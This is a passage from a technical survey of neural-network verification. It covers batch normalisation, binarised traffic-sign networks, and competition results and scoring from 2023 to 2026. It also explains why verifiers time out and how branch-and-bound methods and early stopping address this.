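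Other instances perturb every input value, so the number of perturbed values can't explain all 18 proofs. The radius also matters, but the benchmark's description doesn't state it. The time limits were also generous, at six hours for 18 instances, or an average of 20 minutes each, compared with 100 seconds for the much smaller vision transformers. The result shows that neither size nor max pooling makes an instance infeasible to verify, but it is weak evidence that large image classifiers are easy to verify at radii that matter in practice.

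A second benchmark with max pooling, CCTSDB, supports the same conclusion. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV each settled all 39 of its instances, 11 with proofs and 28 with counterexamples. Only two input values vary in this benchmark, so the perturbation boxes are again low-dimensional.

### Batch normalisation as a scale and a shift

During training, batch normalisation keeps the values in each channel on a similar scale. At inference, it applies a fixed formula to each value x:

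y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + δ) + β.

Here μ and σ² are the average and variance recorded during training, γ and β are learned parameters, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. All five are fixed numbers for a given channel, so the formula reduces to

y = s·x + t, with s = γ/√(σ² + δ) and t = β − s·μ.

If the batch normalisation layer directly follows a convolution, the exporter can fold it into the convolution by multiplying the filter's weights by s and replacing its bias k with s·k + t. For example, if γ = 3, √(σ² + δ) = 2, μ = 5 and β = 1, then s = 1.5 and t = −6.5. A filter with weights +1, −1 and +1 and no bias gives 9 for inputs 4, 2 and 7, and the normalisation turns this into 1.5 · (9 − 5) + 1 = 7. The folded filter has weights 1.5, −1.5 and 1.5 and a bias of −6.5, so it also gives 6 − 3 + 10.5 − 6.5 = 7.

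The scale and shift add no relaxation error. If x lies in [l, u] and s is positive, y lies in [s·l + t, s·u + t], and it reaches both endpoints whenever x does. A negative s only swaps the two endpoints. Scaling multiplies any looseness already in the bounds on x by |s|, but it multiplies the true range by the same factor.

The competition results support this. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks contain batch normalisation, and the best tools still proved more than 60% of the instances in each benchmark. Bright, a new tool in 2026, proved 104 TinyImageNet instances, although its description mentions only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. Presumably either the export or the tool folded the normalisation into the convolutions. The α,β-CROWN team replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation in its vision transformers. Layer normalisation computes the mean and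 variance from the current input, so it stays nonlinear at inference.

### The threshold for a following sign

When sign follows batch normalisation, the two layers together compare x with a threshold. For a positive scale, s·x + t ≥ 0 is equivalent to

x ≥ θ, with θ = −t/s = μ − β√(σ² + δ)/γ.

With the numbers above, θ = 5 − 2/3 ≈ 4.33. If x is a sum of 64 signs, it is always even, so the neuron outputs +1 when x is at least 6. This happens when at least 35 inputs agree with their weights. If the scale is negative, the inequality reverses and the neuron outputs +1 when x ≤ θ. If the scale is zero, the output is constant.

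For a binarised network, replacing the batch normalisation layer with a threshold is better than folding it into the weights, because the weights stay binary. Folding would turn weights of ±1 into values such as ±1.5, which a solver that counts agreements between inputs and weights could not use directly.

### Why benchmark authors still list it as hard

One reason is missing tool support. Postovan and Erașcu report that none of the image-classification benchmarks in the 2022 competition used binarised convolutions or batch normalisation, and that no tool from that year could handle their networks. If a tool's parser does not recognise an operator, the tool fails before verification begins, even if the layer is mathematically simple.

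Exporting the network in training mode creates a different problem, because the scale and shift then depend on the input. If a channel contains only the values 1 and 3, their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so normalisation gives −1 and 1. If a perturbation changes the 3 to a 5, the mean becomes 3 and the standard deviation becomes 2, so the result is again −1 and 1. The layer has erased the perturbation, so the exported network may appear more robust than the one in use.

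An exporter can't simply fold the normalisation into the preceding convolution when a pool lies between them. Folding it into the next convolution works only if no activation comes first, and zero padding causes errors at the image border because the folded layer would also shift the padded zeros. In the traffic-sign networks, a sign function comes next, so the threshold is the natural solution.

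Folding can change the result when a sum lies on the threshold. Suppose s = 0.7, μ = 3, β = 0 and the sum is 3. The original formula gives 0.7 · (3 − 3) = 0, so sign returns +1. If the folded network stores the shift as −2.1, double-precision arithmetic gives 0.7 · 3 − 2.1 ≈ −0.0000000000000004, and sign returns −1. Such a small error would barely change the output of a ReLU, but it changes the output of sign by 2. A threshold such as 4.33 is safe for sums that can only be even, because the nearest possible values are 4 and 6. The first layer has no such margin, since its real-valued pixels can bring a sum arbitrarily close to the threshold.

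### Which layers can change places

Postovan and Erașcu note that binarisation and max pooling can be swapped without changing the result. This works because sign never decreases as its input grows, so the largest input also has the largest sign:

sign(max(a, b)) = max(sign(a), sign(b)).

The same holds for ReLU, and for batch normalisation with a positive scale. A negative scale reverses the order of the values, so the largest input becomes the smallest output. For example, a window might contain the values 2 and 8, with a scale of −1 and a shift of 4. If pooling comes first, it keeps 8, normalisation turns 8 into −4, and the sign layer outputs −1. If normalisation comes first, it produces 2 and −4, pooling keeps 2, and the sign layer outputs +1. To swap the layers correctly, the exporter would have to replace max pooling with min pooling in every channel that has a negative scale.

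Negative scales may well occur in the traffic-sign networks, because ordinary training does not force a learned scale to be positive. The parameter counts are consistent with learned scales. The largest network has 2,368 real-valued parameters and the middle one has 832, while Postovan and Erașcu give them 1,024 and 256 neurons. The difference of 1,536 parameters is exactly two per additional neuron, which would be one learned scale and one learned shift.

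Sign and batch normalisation can't be swapped, but Postovan and Erașcu's description of the networks leaves their order ambiguous. They list the order within a block as convolution, binarisation, max pooling and batch normalisation. If the file followed this order, the normalisation would receive only −1 and +1, and the next sign could only keep each value, flip it or make it constant. In Larq, however, a binarised convolution applies sign to its inputs, so the sign belongs after the previous block's normalisation. Anyone who writes an encoding by hand should take the order from the exported graph.

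### One block from sums to signs

In Larq's order, a block computes sums of signs, pools them, normalises the result and passes it to the next sign function. Suppose that each sum in a 2-by-2 window has 64 inputs, six of them unstable. The 58 stable inputs contribute 2, 8, −4 and 0 to the four sums, and the unstable ones can change each sum by up to 6. The normalisation uses the scale 1.5 and shift −6.5 from above.

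| Step | What the verifier knows | Precision lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolution | Sums in [−4, 8], [2, 14], [−10, 2] and [−6, 6] | It treats the unstable signs as independent |
| Max pooling | Result in [2, 14] | It no longer knows which sum is the largest |
| Batch normalisation | Result in [−3.5, 14.5] | None |
| Next sign | −1 or +1 | The relaxation has a gap of 2 |

The convolution causes the first serious loss of precision. Neighbouring filters overlap and all the signs depend on the same pixels, so many combinations of the six unstable signs may be impossible. The next sign can be −1 only if all four sums are below 4.33. For the second sum, this requires at least five of its six unstable inputs to take the unfavourable value. If no such combination can occur within the box, the neuron is stable at +1, but bounding each sum separately can't show this.

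The pool does little damage here. Interval bounds on the maximum are exact for the given ranges of the sums, and the pool can even remove instability. With a positive scale, one sum that is certainly above the threshold fixes the next sign at +1, whatever the other three do. Suppose that a share q of the sums could fall on either side of the threshold, that the rest are equally likely to be above or below it, and that all four are independent. The share of unstable signs after the pool is then

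((1 + q)/2)⁴ − ((1 − q)/2)⁴ = (q + q³)/2.

If 9% of the sums are undecided, only about 4.5% of the pooled signs are undecided. A filter with 64 inputs would then receive about three unstable signs instead of six. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because neighbouring sums tend to be undecided together.

If the next sign remains unstable, the loss carries over to every filter in the next block that uses that position.

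## The traffic-sign benchmark and its results from 2023 to 2026

In the 2023 competition, tools found counterexamples to 42 of the 45 instances in Postovan and Erașcu's traffic-sign benchmark and proved none robust. Two versions of these results exist, and they differ on which tools gave wrong answers.

### The three networks

Postovan and Erașcu trained their networks on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images in 43 classes. Adding a max pool after each convolution of the smallest network cut the number of weights from 1,005,584 to 52,016, but accuracy fell from 81.54% to 1.42%, which is worse than random guessing. Adding batch normalisation after the second pool raised it to 39.55%. Without the pools, batch normalisation lowered accuracy from 81.54% to 73.11%.

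The two larger networks use pooling and batch normalisation together, and add a third convolution and another fully connected layer.

| | 30 × 30 pixels | 48 × 48 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutions (filters, size) | 16 of 3 × 3, 32 of 2 × 2 | 32 of 5 × 5, 64 of 5 × 5, 64 of 3 × 3 | 32 of 5 × 5, 64 of 5 × 5, 64 of 3 × 3 |
| Max pools | none | after the first two convolutions | after all three |
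| Neurons in the extra layer | none | 256 | 1,024 |
| Binary parameters | 1,005,584 | 904,288 | 1,772,896 |
| Real parameters | 0 | 832 | 2,368 |
| All parameters | 1,005,584 | 905,120 | 1,775,264 |
| Sign neurons | 35,872 | 24,064 | 42,240 |
| Accuracy on German signs | 81.54% | 95.28% | 96.45% |
| Accuracy on Belgian signs | not reported | 87.78% | 88.17% |
| Accuracy on Chinese signs | not reported | 83.90% | 81.50% |

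Most of the parameters are in the fully connected layers. In the largest network, the convolutions have 2,400, 51,200 and 36,864 weights. The last pool leaves 5 · 5 · 64 = 1,600 values. Connecting them to 1,024 neurons takes 1,638,400 weights, and connecting those neurons to the 43 scores takes 44,032 more. The middle network has the fewest parameters and the fewest sign neurons, so by these measures it should be easier to verify than the smallest one.

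The Belgian and Chinese figures cover only the 23 Belgian and 15 Chinese classes that also exist in the German set. Postovan and Erașcu relabelled these classes and dropped the rest, which left 1,818 Belgian and 1,590 Chinese images. They picked the two larger networks for their accuracy on these same test sets, so the figures are probably slightly too high. For comparison, the best conventional network they cite reaches 99.46% on the German signs, and humans reach 98.84%.

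### The 45 instances

Postovan and Erașcu (2023) built the benchmark in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks for Enhanced Traffic Sign Recognition*. They drew three test images at random for each network, wrote a property file for each image at each of five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 brightness levels), and allowed 480 seconds per instance. No tool from 2022 could handle the networks. In 2023, at least two entrants nominated the benchmark for scoring, and four of the seven tools attempted it: α,β-CROWN, Marabou, PyRAT and NeuralSAT.

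Postovan and Erașcu don't mention removing images that a network misclassifies. If they kept them, the chance that the smallest network misclassifies at least one of its three images is 1 − 0.8154³, or about 46%. If the property file names the true class, all five instances for a misclassified image are trivial.

### Two versions of the 2023 scores

Postovan and Erașcu published their results while the competition report was still a draft. The final figures are in Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*.

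| Tool | Postovan and Erașcu: counterexamples / penalties | Final report: counterexamples / penalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 39 / 3 | 42 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 31 / 4 | 0 / 35 |
| Marabou | 18 / 1 | 19 / 0 |
| PyRAT | 7 / 1 | 8 / 0 |

Neither version contains a proof. Traffic signs was the only scored benchmark in 2023 on which no tool proved anything.

For each tool, the number of counterexamples plus the number of penalties is the same in both versions, so the organisers probably judged the same answers twice and reached different verdicts. This changed the ranking. Marabou led the earlier version with 30 points, ahead of α,β-CROWN with −60. In the final version, α,β-CROWN has 420 points and Marabou has 190, while NeuralSAT falls from −290 to −5,250.

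Postovan and Erașcu also contradict their own table. In the abstract, they put the number of solved instances between 6 and 36, apparently by subtracting the penalties from 7 and 39, although those counts already exclude them. In the introduction, they say Marabou gave the most correct answers, 18. It had the highest score, but α,β-CROWN gave 39 correct answers and NeuralSAT gave 31.

### Which instances remained unsolved

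Brix and colleagues list every tool's time on every instance, numbered from 0 to 44. No tool has an accepted counterexample for instances 5, 6 and 35. (The list's result column is unreliable, since it shows UNSAT even for instances with accepted counterexamples.)

The list doesn't identify the network, image or radius, but Marabou's times suggest the order. The instances seem to come in blocks of five, one block per image, with the radius rising from 1 to 15. These are Marabou's times in seconds for the four blocks that it solved only in part:

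| Instances | Radius 1 | Radius 3 | Radius 5 | Radius 10 | Radius 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10–14 | none | 47.3 | 7.06 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 15–19 | none | none | none | none | 276 |
| 30–34 | none | none | none | none | 9.07 |
| 40–44 | none | none | 121 | 21.1 | 1.01 |

A larger box contains every counterexample of a smaller one, so finding one should generally get easier as the radius grows. In each block, Marabou succeeded only towards the end, and where it succeeded more than once, its times never increased. If this order is right, instances 5 and 6 are the second image of the first network at radii 1 and 3, and instance 35 is the second image of the third network at radius 1. The first network is probably the smallest and the third the largest, because α,β-CROWN's times rise slightly over the list, but this is weak evidence.

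Whatever the order, nine instances have a radius of 1 and only three instances are unsolved. So at least six of the nine images have a counterexample that changes no input value by more than one brightness level.

For two images, instances 0–4 and 25–29, Marabou took 0.01 seconds or less at all five radii. Both images may violate the property even without perturbation, either because the network misclassifies them or because two classes tie. Running the networks on the nine original images would show whether this is the case. If it is, the ten instances from these two images don't measure the effect of perturbations.

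### Whether the unsolved instances are robust

All three unsolved instances may be robust. α,β-CROWN typically took only two or three seconds to find a counterexample, and it found one at every larger radius for the same two images. If the three instances are robust, the radius at which the network stops being robust is between 3 and 5 for one image and between 1 and 3 for the other.

However, a failed search is weak evidence that no counterexample exists. Marabou found none for 26 instances, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 23 of them. α,β-CROWN could likewise have missed counterexamples for the other three, especially since gradient-based attacks work poorly on sign networks.

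Postovan and Erașcu planned to test whether more time would help. It might help Marabou, which needed between 7 and 276 seconds for six of its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN is less likely to benefit, because its searches succeeded within seconds or not at all.

A rough calculation for the smallest network shows why proofs are difficult even at small radii. Suppose the first-layer sums on the original image are spread evenly between −1,000 and 1,000. At radius 1, a sum can move by up to 27, so about 2.7% of the first-layer neurons are unstable. A second-layer filter with 64 inputs then has 1.7 unstable inputs on average, which makes about 17% of the second-layer neurons unstable. In total, about 4,300 neurons are unstable.

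Interval bounds can prove that the correct class beats a rival only if stable neurons favour it at more than half of the positions where the two classes' weights differ. With 17% of the positions unstable, the stable ones must favour the correct class about 60% of the time, against each of the 42 rivals. At radius 3, about half of the second layer is unstable, so nearly every stable position would have to favour the correct class. Branch and bound can improve on these bounds, but it starts with thousands of neurons to split.

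Much smaller radii would make proofs possible. If all pixel values are whole numbers, as in Postovan and Erașcu's example file, every first-layer sum in the smallest network is also a whole number. A nonzero sum is therefore at least 1 from zero, and a radius below 1/27 can't change its sign. The scores are then constant over the whole box unless some sum is zero. Such instances would be easy, but they would test whether a tool can prove anything about a network with these layers.

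### What the re-scoring explains

Postovan and Erașcu left the cause of the wrong answers open. The most useful clue is a rule that the organisers had to clarify after the event, which required each counterexample file to contain an input and the network's output on it. According to Brix and colleagues, some files omitted the output or gave one that differed from ONNX Runtime's. The organisers decided to ignore the submitted outputs and recompute them from the inputs.

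They also published an alternative ranking that penalizes missing or incorrect outputs. In that ranking, α,β-CROWN's overall score is 830.9 instead of 930.9. A tool loses exactly 100 points when its result on one benchmark drops from the best score to zero. The traffic-sign results are consistent with such a drop, since the three penalties in Postovan and Erașcu's table leave α,β-CROWN with a negative score, which counts as zero. But Brix and colleagues don't break down the alternative ranking by benchmark, so attributing the lost points to the traffic-sign benchmark is an inference.

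If that is correct, the five penalties for α,β-CROWN, Marabou and PyRAT were for the recorded outputs, not the inputs. The final scoring accepted every counterexample from these three tools, so there is no reason to count the five answers as false claims of non-robustness.

### How rounding could change whole units

Rounding could explain why a tool's recorded output differs from ONNX Runtime's. In the smallest network, though, the rounding can't come from the output layer, which adds 23,328 terms of −1 or +1. Single-precision arithmetic adds whole numbers of that size exactly, in any order.

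The first layer is more vulnerable to rounding differences because a counterexample may contain fractional pixel values. If a sum is almost zero, one program may round it to a small positive number and another to a small negative one, so the next sign function returns +1 in one program and −1 in the other.

Each first-layer sign in this network feeds up to 128 second-layer sums (32 filters at four positions), and flipping it changes each sum by 2. If the signs behave randomly, a change of 2 flips the sign of about 10% of these sums. A rounding difference that flips one first-layer sign therefore flips about 12 second-layer signs, and each of these flips changes every class score by 2. The margin between two classes typically changes by about 10.

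A counterexample with a large negative margin remains valid after such a shift, although the recorded output no longer matches. One that just reaches a tie, which happens easily in the smallest network, may not. The published results don't include margins, so readers can't tell how many counterexamples were close to a tie.

The tolerance that Ladner and colleagues describe for 2026 does not help with this problem, because it allows output errors of at most 0.0001, and a flipped sign changes the scores by whole units.

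### The value of sign at zero

ONNX's Sign operator returns 0 for an input of 0, whereas Larq's sign function returns +1. An exporter can preserve Larq's behaviour by combining operators, as in sign(sign(z) + 0.1), which equals +1 at z = 0. A tool that simplifies this expression to sign(z), or that uses −1 at zero, verifies a different network.

The difference would be large in the smallest network. A sum of 64 random signs is exactly zero about 10% of the time, and this network has no biases or batch normalisation to shift the sum away from zero. About 2,300 of the 23,328 values that reach the output layer would depend on the convention. A tool with the wrong convention would compute different scores for almost every image and should fail on many of the network's instances. Each tool has only one to three disputed answers, which is too few to fit this explanation.

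In the two larger networks, batch normalisation moves the threshold, usually to a value that the sums can't equal exactly, so the convention at zero should hardly matter there. NeuralSAT received 35 penalties, but the smallest network has only 15 instances, so at least 20 of them must have another cause.

### NeuralSAT's 35 penalties

NeuralSAT's failures look systematic. It returned nothing for instances 0 to 9 and received a penalty on every instance from 10 to 44. On seven of those, Marabou found a counterexample in less than 0.01 seconds, so violations were not hard to find. Rounding would probably spoil only some of NeuralSAT's counterexamples.

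At least one penalty, on instance 35, was for an unsupported *sat* answer. No tool produced a valid counterexample for that instance, so the organisers would have accepted an *unsat* answer. Most of the other penalties were probably for *sat* answers too, since the earlier scoring had accepted 31 of those answers as counterexamples. That scoring may have relied on the outputs NeuralSAT recorded, which the organisers later replaced with their own. Possible causes include input values in the wrong order and an incorrectly loaded network.

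Brix and colleagues give a different explanation in a footnote, attributing all 35 of NeuralSAT's penalties to incorrectly parsed constraints in nn4sys, a benchmark of networks for database systems. Their results contradict this, because NeuralSAT has no penalties on nn4sys and 35 on traffic signs. If they named the wrong benchmark, a parsing error would fit the traffic-sign results well. Checking the submitted inputs against the property files would show whether the constraints were the problem.

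### Later editions

A tool that is absent from the benchmark in a later year may still be able to handle it. Marabou's entry in Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, does not list traffic signs among its benchmarks, although it gives the same software version as the year before. The entries for CORA, nnenum and NeVer2, a verifier for ReLU networks, do not list the benchmark either. α,β-CROWN again entered every benchmark.

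According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN did so again in 2026, while ACT did not list traffic signs. A tool's counts from different years are not directly comparable, because the organisers tightened the counterexample check in 2026 and a new random seed would produce different images. Each network has only three images, so replacing one image can change the results of five instances.

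## Why verifiers run out of time or give no answer

A tool scores zero points whether its search was close to a proof, it ran out of memory or it couldn't load the network. On the traffic-sign benchmark in 2026, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT found one. NeuralSAT, NNV, SuperSimple and n2v, a Python successor to NNV, also entered the benchmark, according to their teams. They are missing from its table because Ladner and colleagues leave out any tool that timed out on every instance. "Timed out" must include more than reaching the time limit, since SuperSimple does no search and normally stops by itself. A proposer needs a tool's logs and runtimes to find out why it failed.

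### Telling the causes apart

When a verifier gives no answer, the best first clue to the reason is when the run ended. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested software verifiers with a 900-second limit. More than half of the inconclusive answers came close to that limit, and almost a third came within the first few seconds because many tools rejected the problem.

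| Cause | How the run ends | What to try next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too many cases | At the time limit, with the number of open cases still growing | Another splitting rule or a smaller radius |
| Loose bounds | At the time limit, with the lower bound on the margin barely moving | Tighter bounds, or mixed-integer programming on a small network |
| Too little memory | With a memory error or a killed process, either at the start or late in a long search | Smaller batches or a machine with more memory |
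| Unsupported operator | Within seconds, on every instance of the same network | A simpler export or another tool |
| Crash | At any point, with an error trace | The same instance again, then a smaller one |
| Incomplete method | Before the limit, with *unknown* | A complete tool |

Whether a verifier supports a network can depend on how the network was exported. Agate could not handle operators whose output shape depends on the input, such as dynamic slicing. Exporting the network with a fixed batch size and fixed image dimensions sometimes removes these operators. Problem size can also be a limit. SobolBox returns *unknown* if a problem has more than 21,201 effective inputs, the most its sampling method supports. It therefore returns *unknown* on the VGGNet16 instances that perturb all 150,528 input values.

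One way a verifier can run out of memory is that the bounds for a single case take up too much space. In the smallest traffic-sign network, a full table of coefficients between the two convolutions has 23,328 × 12,544 entries, or about 1.2 GB in single precision. A 24 GB graphics card could hold about 20 such tables. But each neuron in the second layer depends on only 64 neurons in the first, so a tool that stores only the nonzero coefficients needs about 6 MB. The nnenum team made this kind of change for convolutions in 2026.

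A tool can also run out of memory because open cases pile up during the search. If it stores two single-precision bounds for each of this network's 35,872 sign neurons, each case takes up about 287 KB. A million open cases would then need about 287 GB, more than any machine in the competition has. More time won't help a run that runs out of memory, but working on the deepest cases first saves memory because fewer cases stay open.

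More time doesn't help an incomplete method. SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 robust ACAS Xu instances, and the other 85 would remain *unknown* even with unlimited time. Five other tools proved all 85, so these *unknown* answers reflect the limits of the method more than the properties of the network.

### When the search grows too large

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) reports how many cases each method explored and the average time per case. The total time is roughly the product of the two, so a reader can tell from them whether a slow tool needs too many cases or takes too long on each.

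The number of unstable neurons limits how deep the search can go. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) verifies properties that relate several runs of a network. Across four settings, an average of 17.2 to 406.2 of the 2,068 neurons were unstable. Seventeen unstable neurons have about 131,000 combinations of states, which a modern computer can work through, but 406 have about 10^122. A search rarely needs to check every combination, but each split tends to achieve less when many neurons are unstable.

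The lower bound on the margin shows whether the search is likely to finish. Suppose it rises from −0.2 to −0.1 over ten levels of splitting. At the same rate, the proof would need another ten levels, with up to 1,024 times as many cases at the bottom of the tree. If the bound instead rises from −2.0 to −1.9, the proof would need another 190 levels, which is too many even for a much faster computer, so the verifier needs tighter bounds.

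One way to tighten bounds is to reuse what the search has already proved. If a tool has proved the property for every input that switches on neurons 1, 2 and 3 together, it can assume in all other cases that at least one of them is off. With a variable d for each neuron that is 1 when the neuron is on, this becomes

d_1 + d_2 + d_3 ≤ 2.

A constraint like this is called a cutting plane. If neuron 3 had little influence on the proof, the tool may be able to drop it and use the stronger constraint d_1 + d_2 ≤ 1. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduced BICCOS, a method that finds hundreds of useful cutting planes during a search. BICCOS consistently increased the number of instances solved, and α,β-CROWN now includes it. In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that it has already ruled out.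 The team says in the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues that this can cut total running time by more than half on one class of control problems.

Which neuron the verifier splits next also matters, but *Learning to Split* (2025) points out that the best rule for choosing it is very difficult to predict. The paper's own rule, trained by reinforcement learning, solved more instances than Marabou's built-in rules, with the clearest gains on hard ones.

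Changing the order in which a tool explores the cases is less useful for proofs than for finding counterexamples. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) tries the most suspicious cases first, which can lead to a counterexample sooner and end the search. A proof has to cover every case, so if the splits stay the same, the order makes little difference to the total work.

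### The Challenging Certified Training benchmark

Konstantin Kaulen's 2026 benchmark takes its instances from networks for which complete verification takes a lot of computation, even though certified training was meant to make them easier to verify. He ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds. The 2,994 runs that timed out (4.99% of 60,000) took about 832 hours in total.

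The accuracies and timeouts in the table come from Ladner and colleagues. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives an upper bound on the share of images on which the network is both correct and robust.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) | 72.62% |
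| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) | 32.36% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher than the wide network's, but the gap comes from timeouts. Subtracting the certified accuracy and the timeouts from the accuracy leaves 10.92% of images with a counterexample for the narrower network and 10.76% for the wide one. The wide network might therefore be more robust, but a tool would have to settle more of the timeouts to determine that.

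Leaving timeouts out of the statistics hides uncertainty about the true robustness rate. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) limited α,β-CROWN to 45 seconds per query and excluded timeouts from its robustness figures. Timeouts made up 1% to 5% of the queries in the main experiments, so the effect there is small. If 90% of the settled queries are robust and 5% of all queries timed out, the true rate is between 85.5% and 90.5%. If 14.33% timed out, the range would be about 77% to 91%.

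Kaulen grouped each network's instances by how long α,β-CROWN had taken, then randomly drew two that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that timed out. This gave ten instances per network and 60 in total, including 18 timeouts. Timeouts therefore make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original runs, so the percentage solved in the competition doesn't describe the networks as a whole.

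The competition allowed six hours for the 60 instances, an average of 360 seconds each. α,β-CROWN settled 38, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple proved nothing but found 11 counterexamples, as many as any other tool. In trial runs with a longer time limit, α,β-CROWN had settled 42 of these instances. The instances were sampled by α,β-CROWN's runtime, so the hardest group is hard for that tool in particular, and another tool might settle some of those instances quickly.

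### Relusplitter: the same function, harder to verify

A network's weights and layers can make it hard to verify even if the function it computes is simple. Relusplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites the network in an existing instance into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons, so the correct answer stays the same.

A rewrite of a single neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose the neuron's input z lies between 1 and 3, so that it is always on and needs no relaxation. For every z,

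z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

Replacing z with the right-hand side before applying the original ReLU adds two neurons without changing the function, apart from possible rounding differences. Both new neurons are unstable because they switch at z = 2, in the middle of the range.

Now let the margin be 0.3 + ReLU(z) − z, where z also reaches the output by another path. In the original network, the neuron is linear over the box, so linear bounds give the exact margin of 0.3. In the rewritten network, the triangle relaxation allows ReLU(z − 2) to be 0 and ReLU(2 − z) to be 0.5 when z = 2. The reconstructed value is then 1.5 instead of 2, which lowers the bound on the margin to −0.2. Splitting at z = 2 restores the exact value, but if a tool has to split for each of k rewritten neurons, it may have to check 2^k cases.

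The 2026 benchmark has 120 instances, some original and some rewritten, based on ACAS Xu and three older image benchmarks. Seven tools found all 24 counterexamples, but their proof counts ranged from 9 for n2v to 96 for α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck. This is the expected pattern if unstable neurons obstruct proofs more than attacks, because an attack needs only the network's outputs and gradients, which the rewriting barely changes.

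The rewritten instances had three times the time limit of the originals, but this doesn't measure how much slower the tools ran. The published totals don't either, because they pool both kinds of instance. Measuring the slowdown requires comparing each tool's runtime on an original with its runtime on the rewritten version. Both versions compute the same function, so any consistent difference must come from how the network represents it. A user with a slow instance can try rewriting the network in a simpler equivalent form, for example by merging consecutive linear layers or removing neurons that are always off.

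### What more time buys

A cactus plot is the usual way to show the effect of a time limit. It sorts the instances a tool solved from fastest to slowest and plots the time against the number solved. A point at 120 instances and 30 seconds means the tool would have solved 120 instances with a limit of 30 seconds each. A little more time brings many more answers where the curve is flat, but even a much longer limit brings few where it is steep.

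The curves often end steeply because of how search trees grow. If each level of splitting doubles the number of cases, doubling the time limit allows only one more level. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, ran three verifiers with a limit of 600 seconds on modern graphics processors. The table shows the results for α,β-CROWN on five of their benchmarks. The last column is the average time per solved instance, assuming that every unsolved instance ran to the limit.

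| Benchmark | Solved / total | Total time | Mean time per solved instance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | 251 / 500 | 41.86 h | 5 s |
| Marabou (CIFAR-10 networks) | 193 / 500 | 51.73 h | 11 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 361 / 500 | 24.73 h | 16 s |
| Oval21 | 210 / 500 | 50.47 h | 37 s |
| MNIST, 5_100 network | 868 / 960 | 31.44 h | 67 s |

On ViT, the solved instances took a total of about 1,300 seconds, so at most four of them needed more than 300 seconds. Halving the time limit to 300 seconds would have saved almost 21 hours and lost at most four answers. Solved instances took longer on average on the MNIST network, so a shorter limit could have lost many more answers there.

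A tool's rank can also depend on the time limit. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) compared two methods that first verify a simplified network and refine it when necessary. They performed similarly at short limits, but the newer method did clearly better with more time, and it finished 2,674 runs in total, compared with 1,618 for the older one. The paper also warns that slight changes to the input can lead to very different search paths and runtimes. A tool that solves an instance in 95 seconds under a 100-second limit may well time out after a trivial change to the file, so differences of one or two solved instances between tools mean little.

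Cactus plots don't show which instances a tool solved, so two tools with identical curves may have solved different ones. A list of runtimes per instance shows which ones each tool solved. On the first 45 ACAS Xu instances in 2026, nnenum needed between 0.99 and 77.5 seconds, so some instances required much more search than others. SobolBox needed between 64.9 and 69.1 seconds for every one, which suggests a fixed amount of sampling regardless of difficulty. If its limit had been 60 seconds instead of 116, it would have answered none of the 45.

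### Stopping hopeless runs early

If a run is going to time out, the user loses nothing by stopping it early. Kaulen and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise such runs. Every 10 seconds, it classifies the run using features of the instance and of the search so far. Fixed features include the margin on the original image, the initial bounds, the result of the attack and the number of unstable neurons. Others change during the run, such as the depth of the tree, the share of branches already proved, the current bounds and the time per batch.

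At each checkpoint, a separate random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, predicts whether the run will time out. The method stops the run and returns *unknown* only if the predicted probability of a timeout exceeds 99%. It may therefore stop a run that would have produced an answer, but it can't introduce a false answer.

The method reduced running time by an average of 64% across all tools and benchmarks. For α,β-CROWN, it cut the running time on ViT from 41.86 hours to 1.94 without losing an answer, and on the Marabou benchmark from 51.73 hours to 2.47 with one answer lost. Running time on the MNIST network fell by only 30%, because the tool had spent much of it on instances that it eventually solved. The largest loss was 10 of 979 answers, on a small convolutional network. Only one of that network's 980 instances had timed out, so the classifier had almost no timeouts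 to train on.

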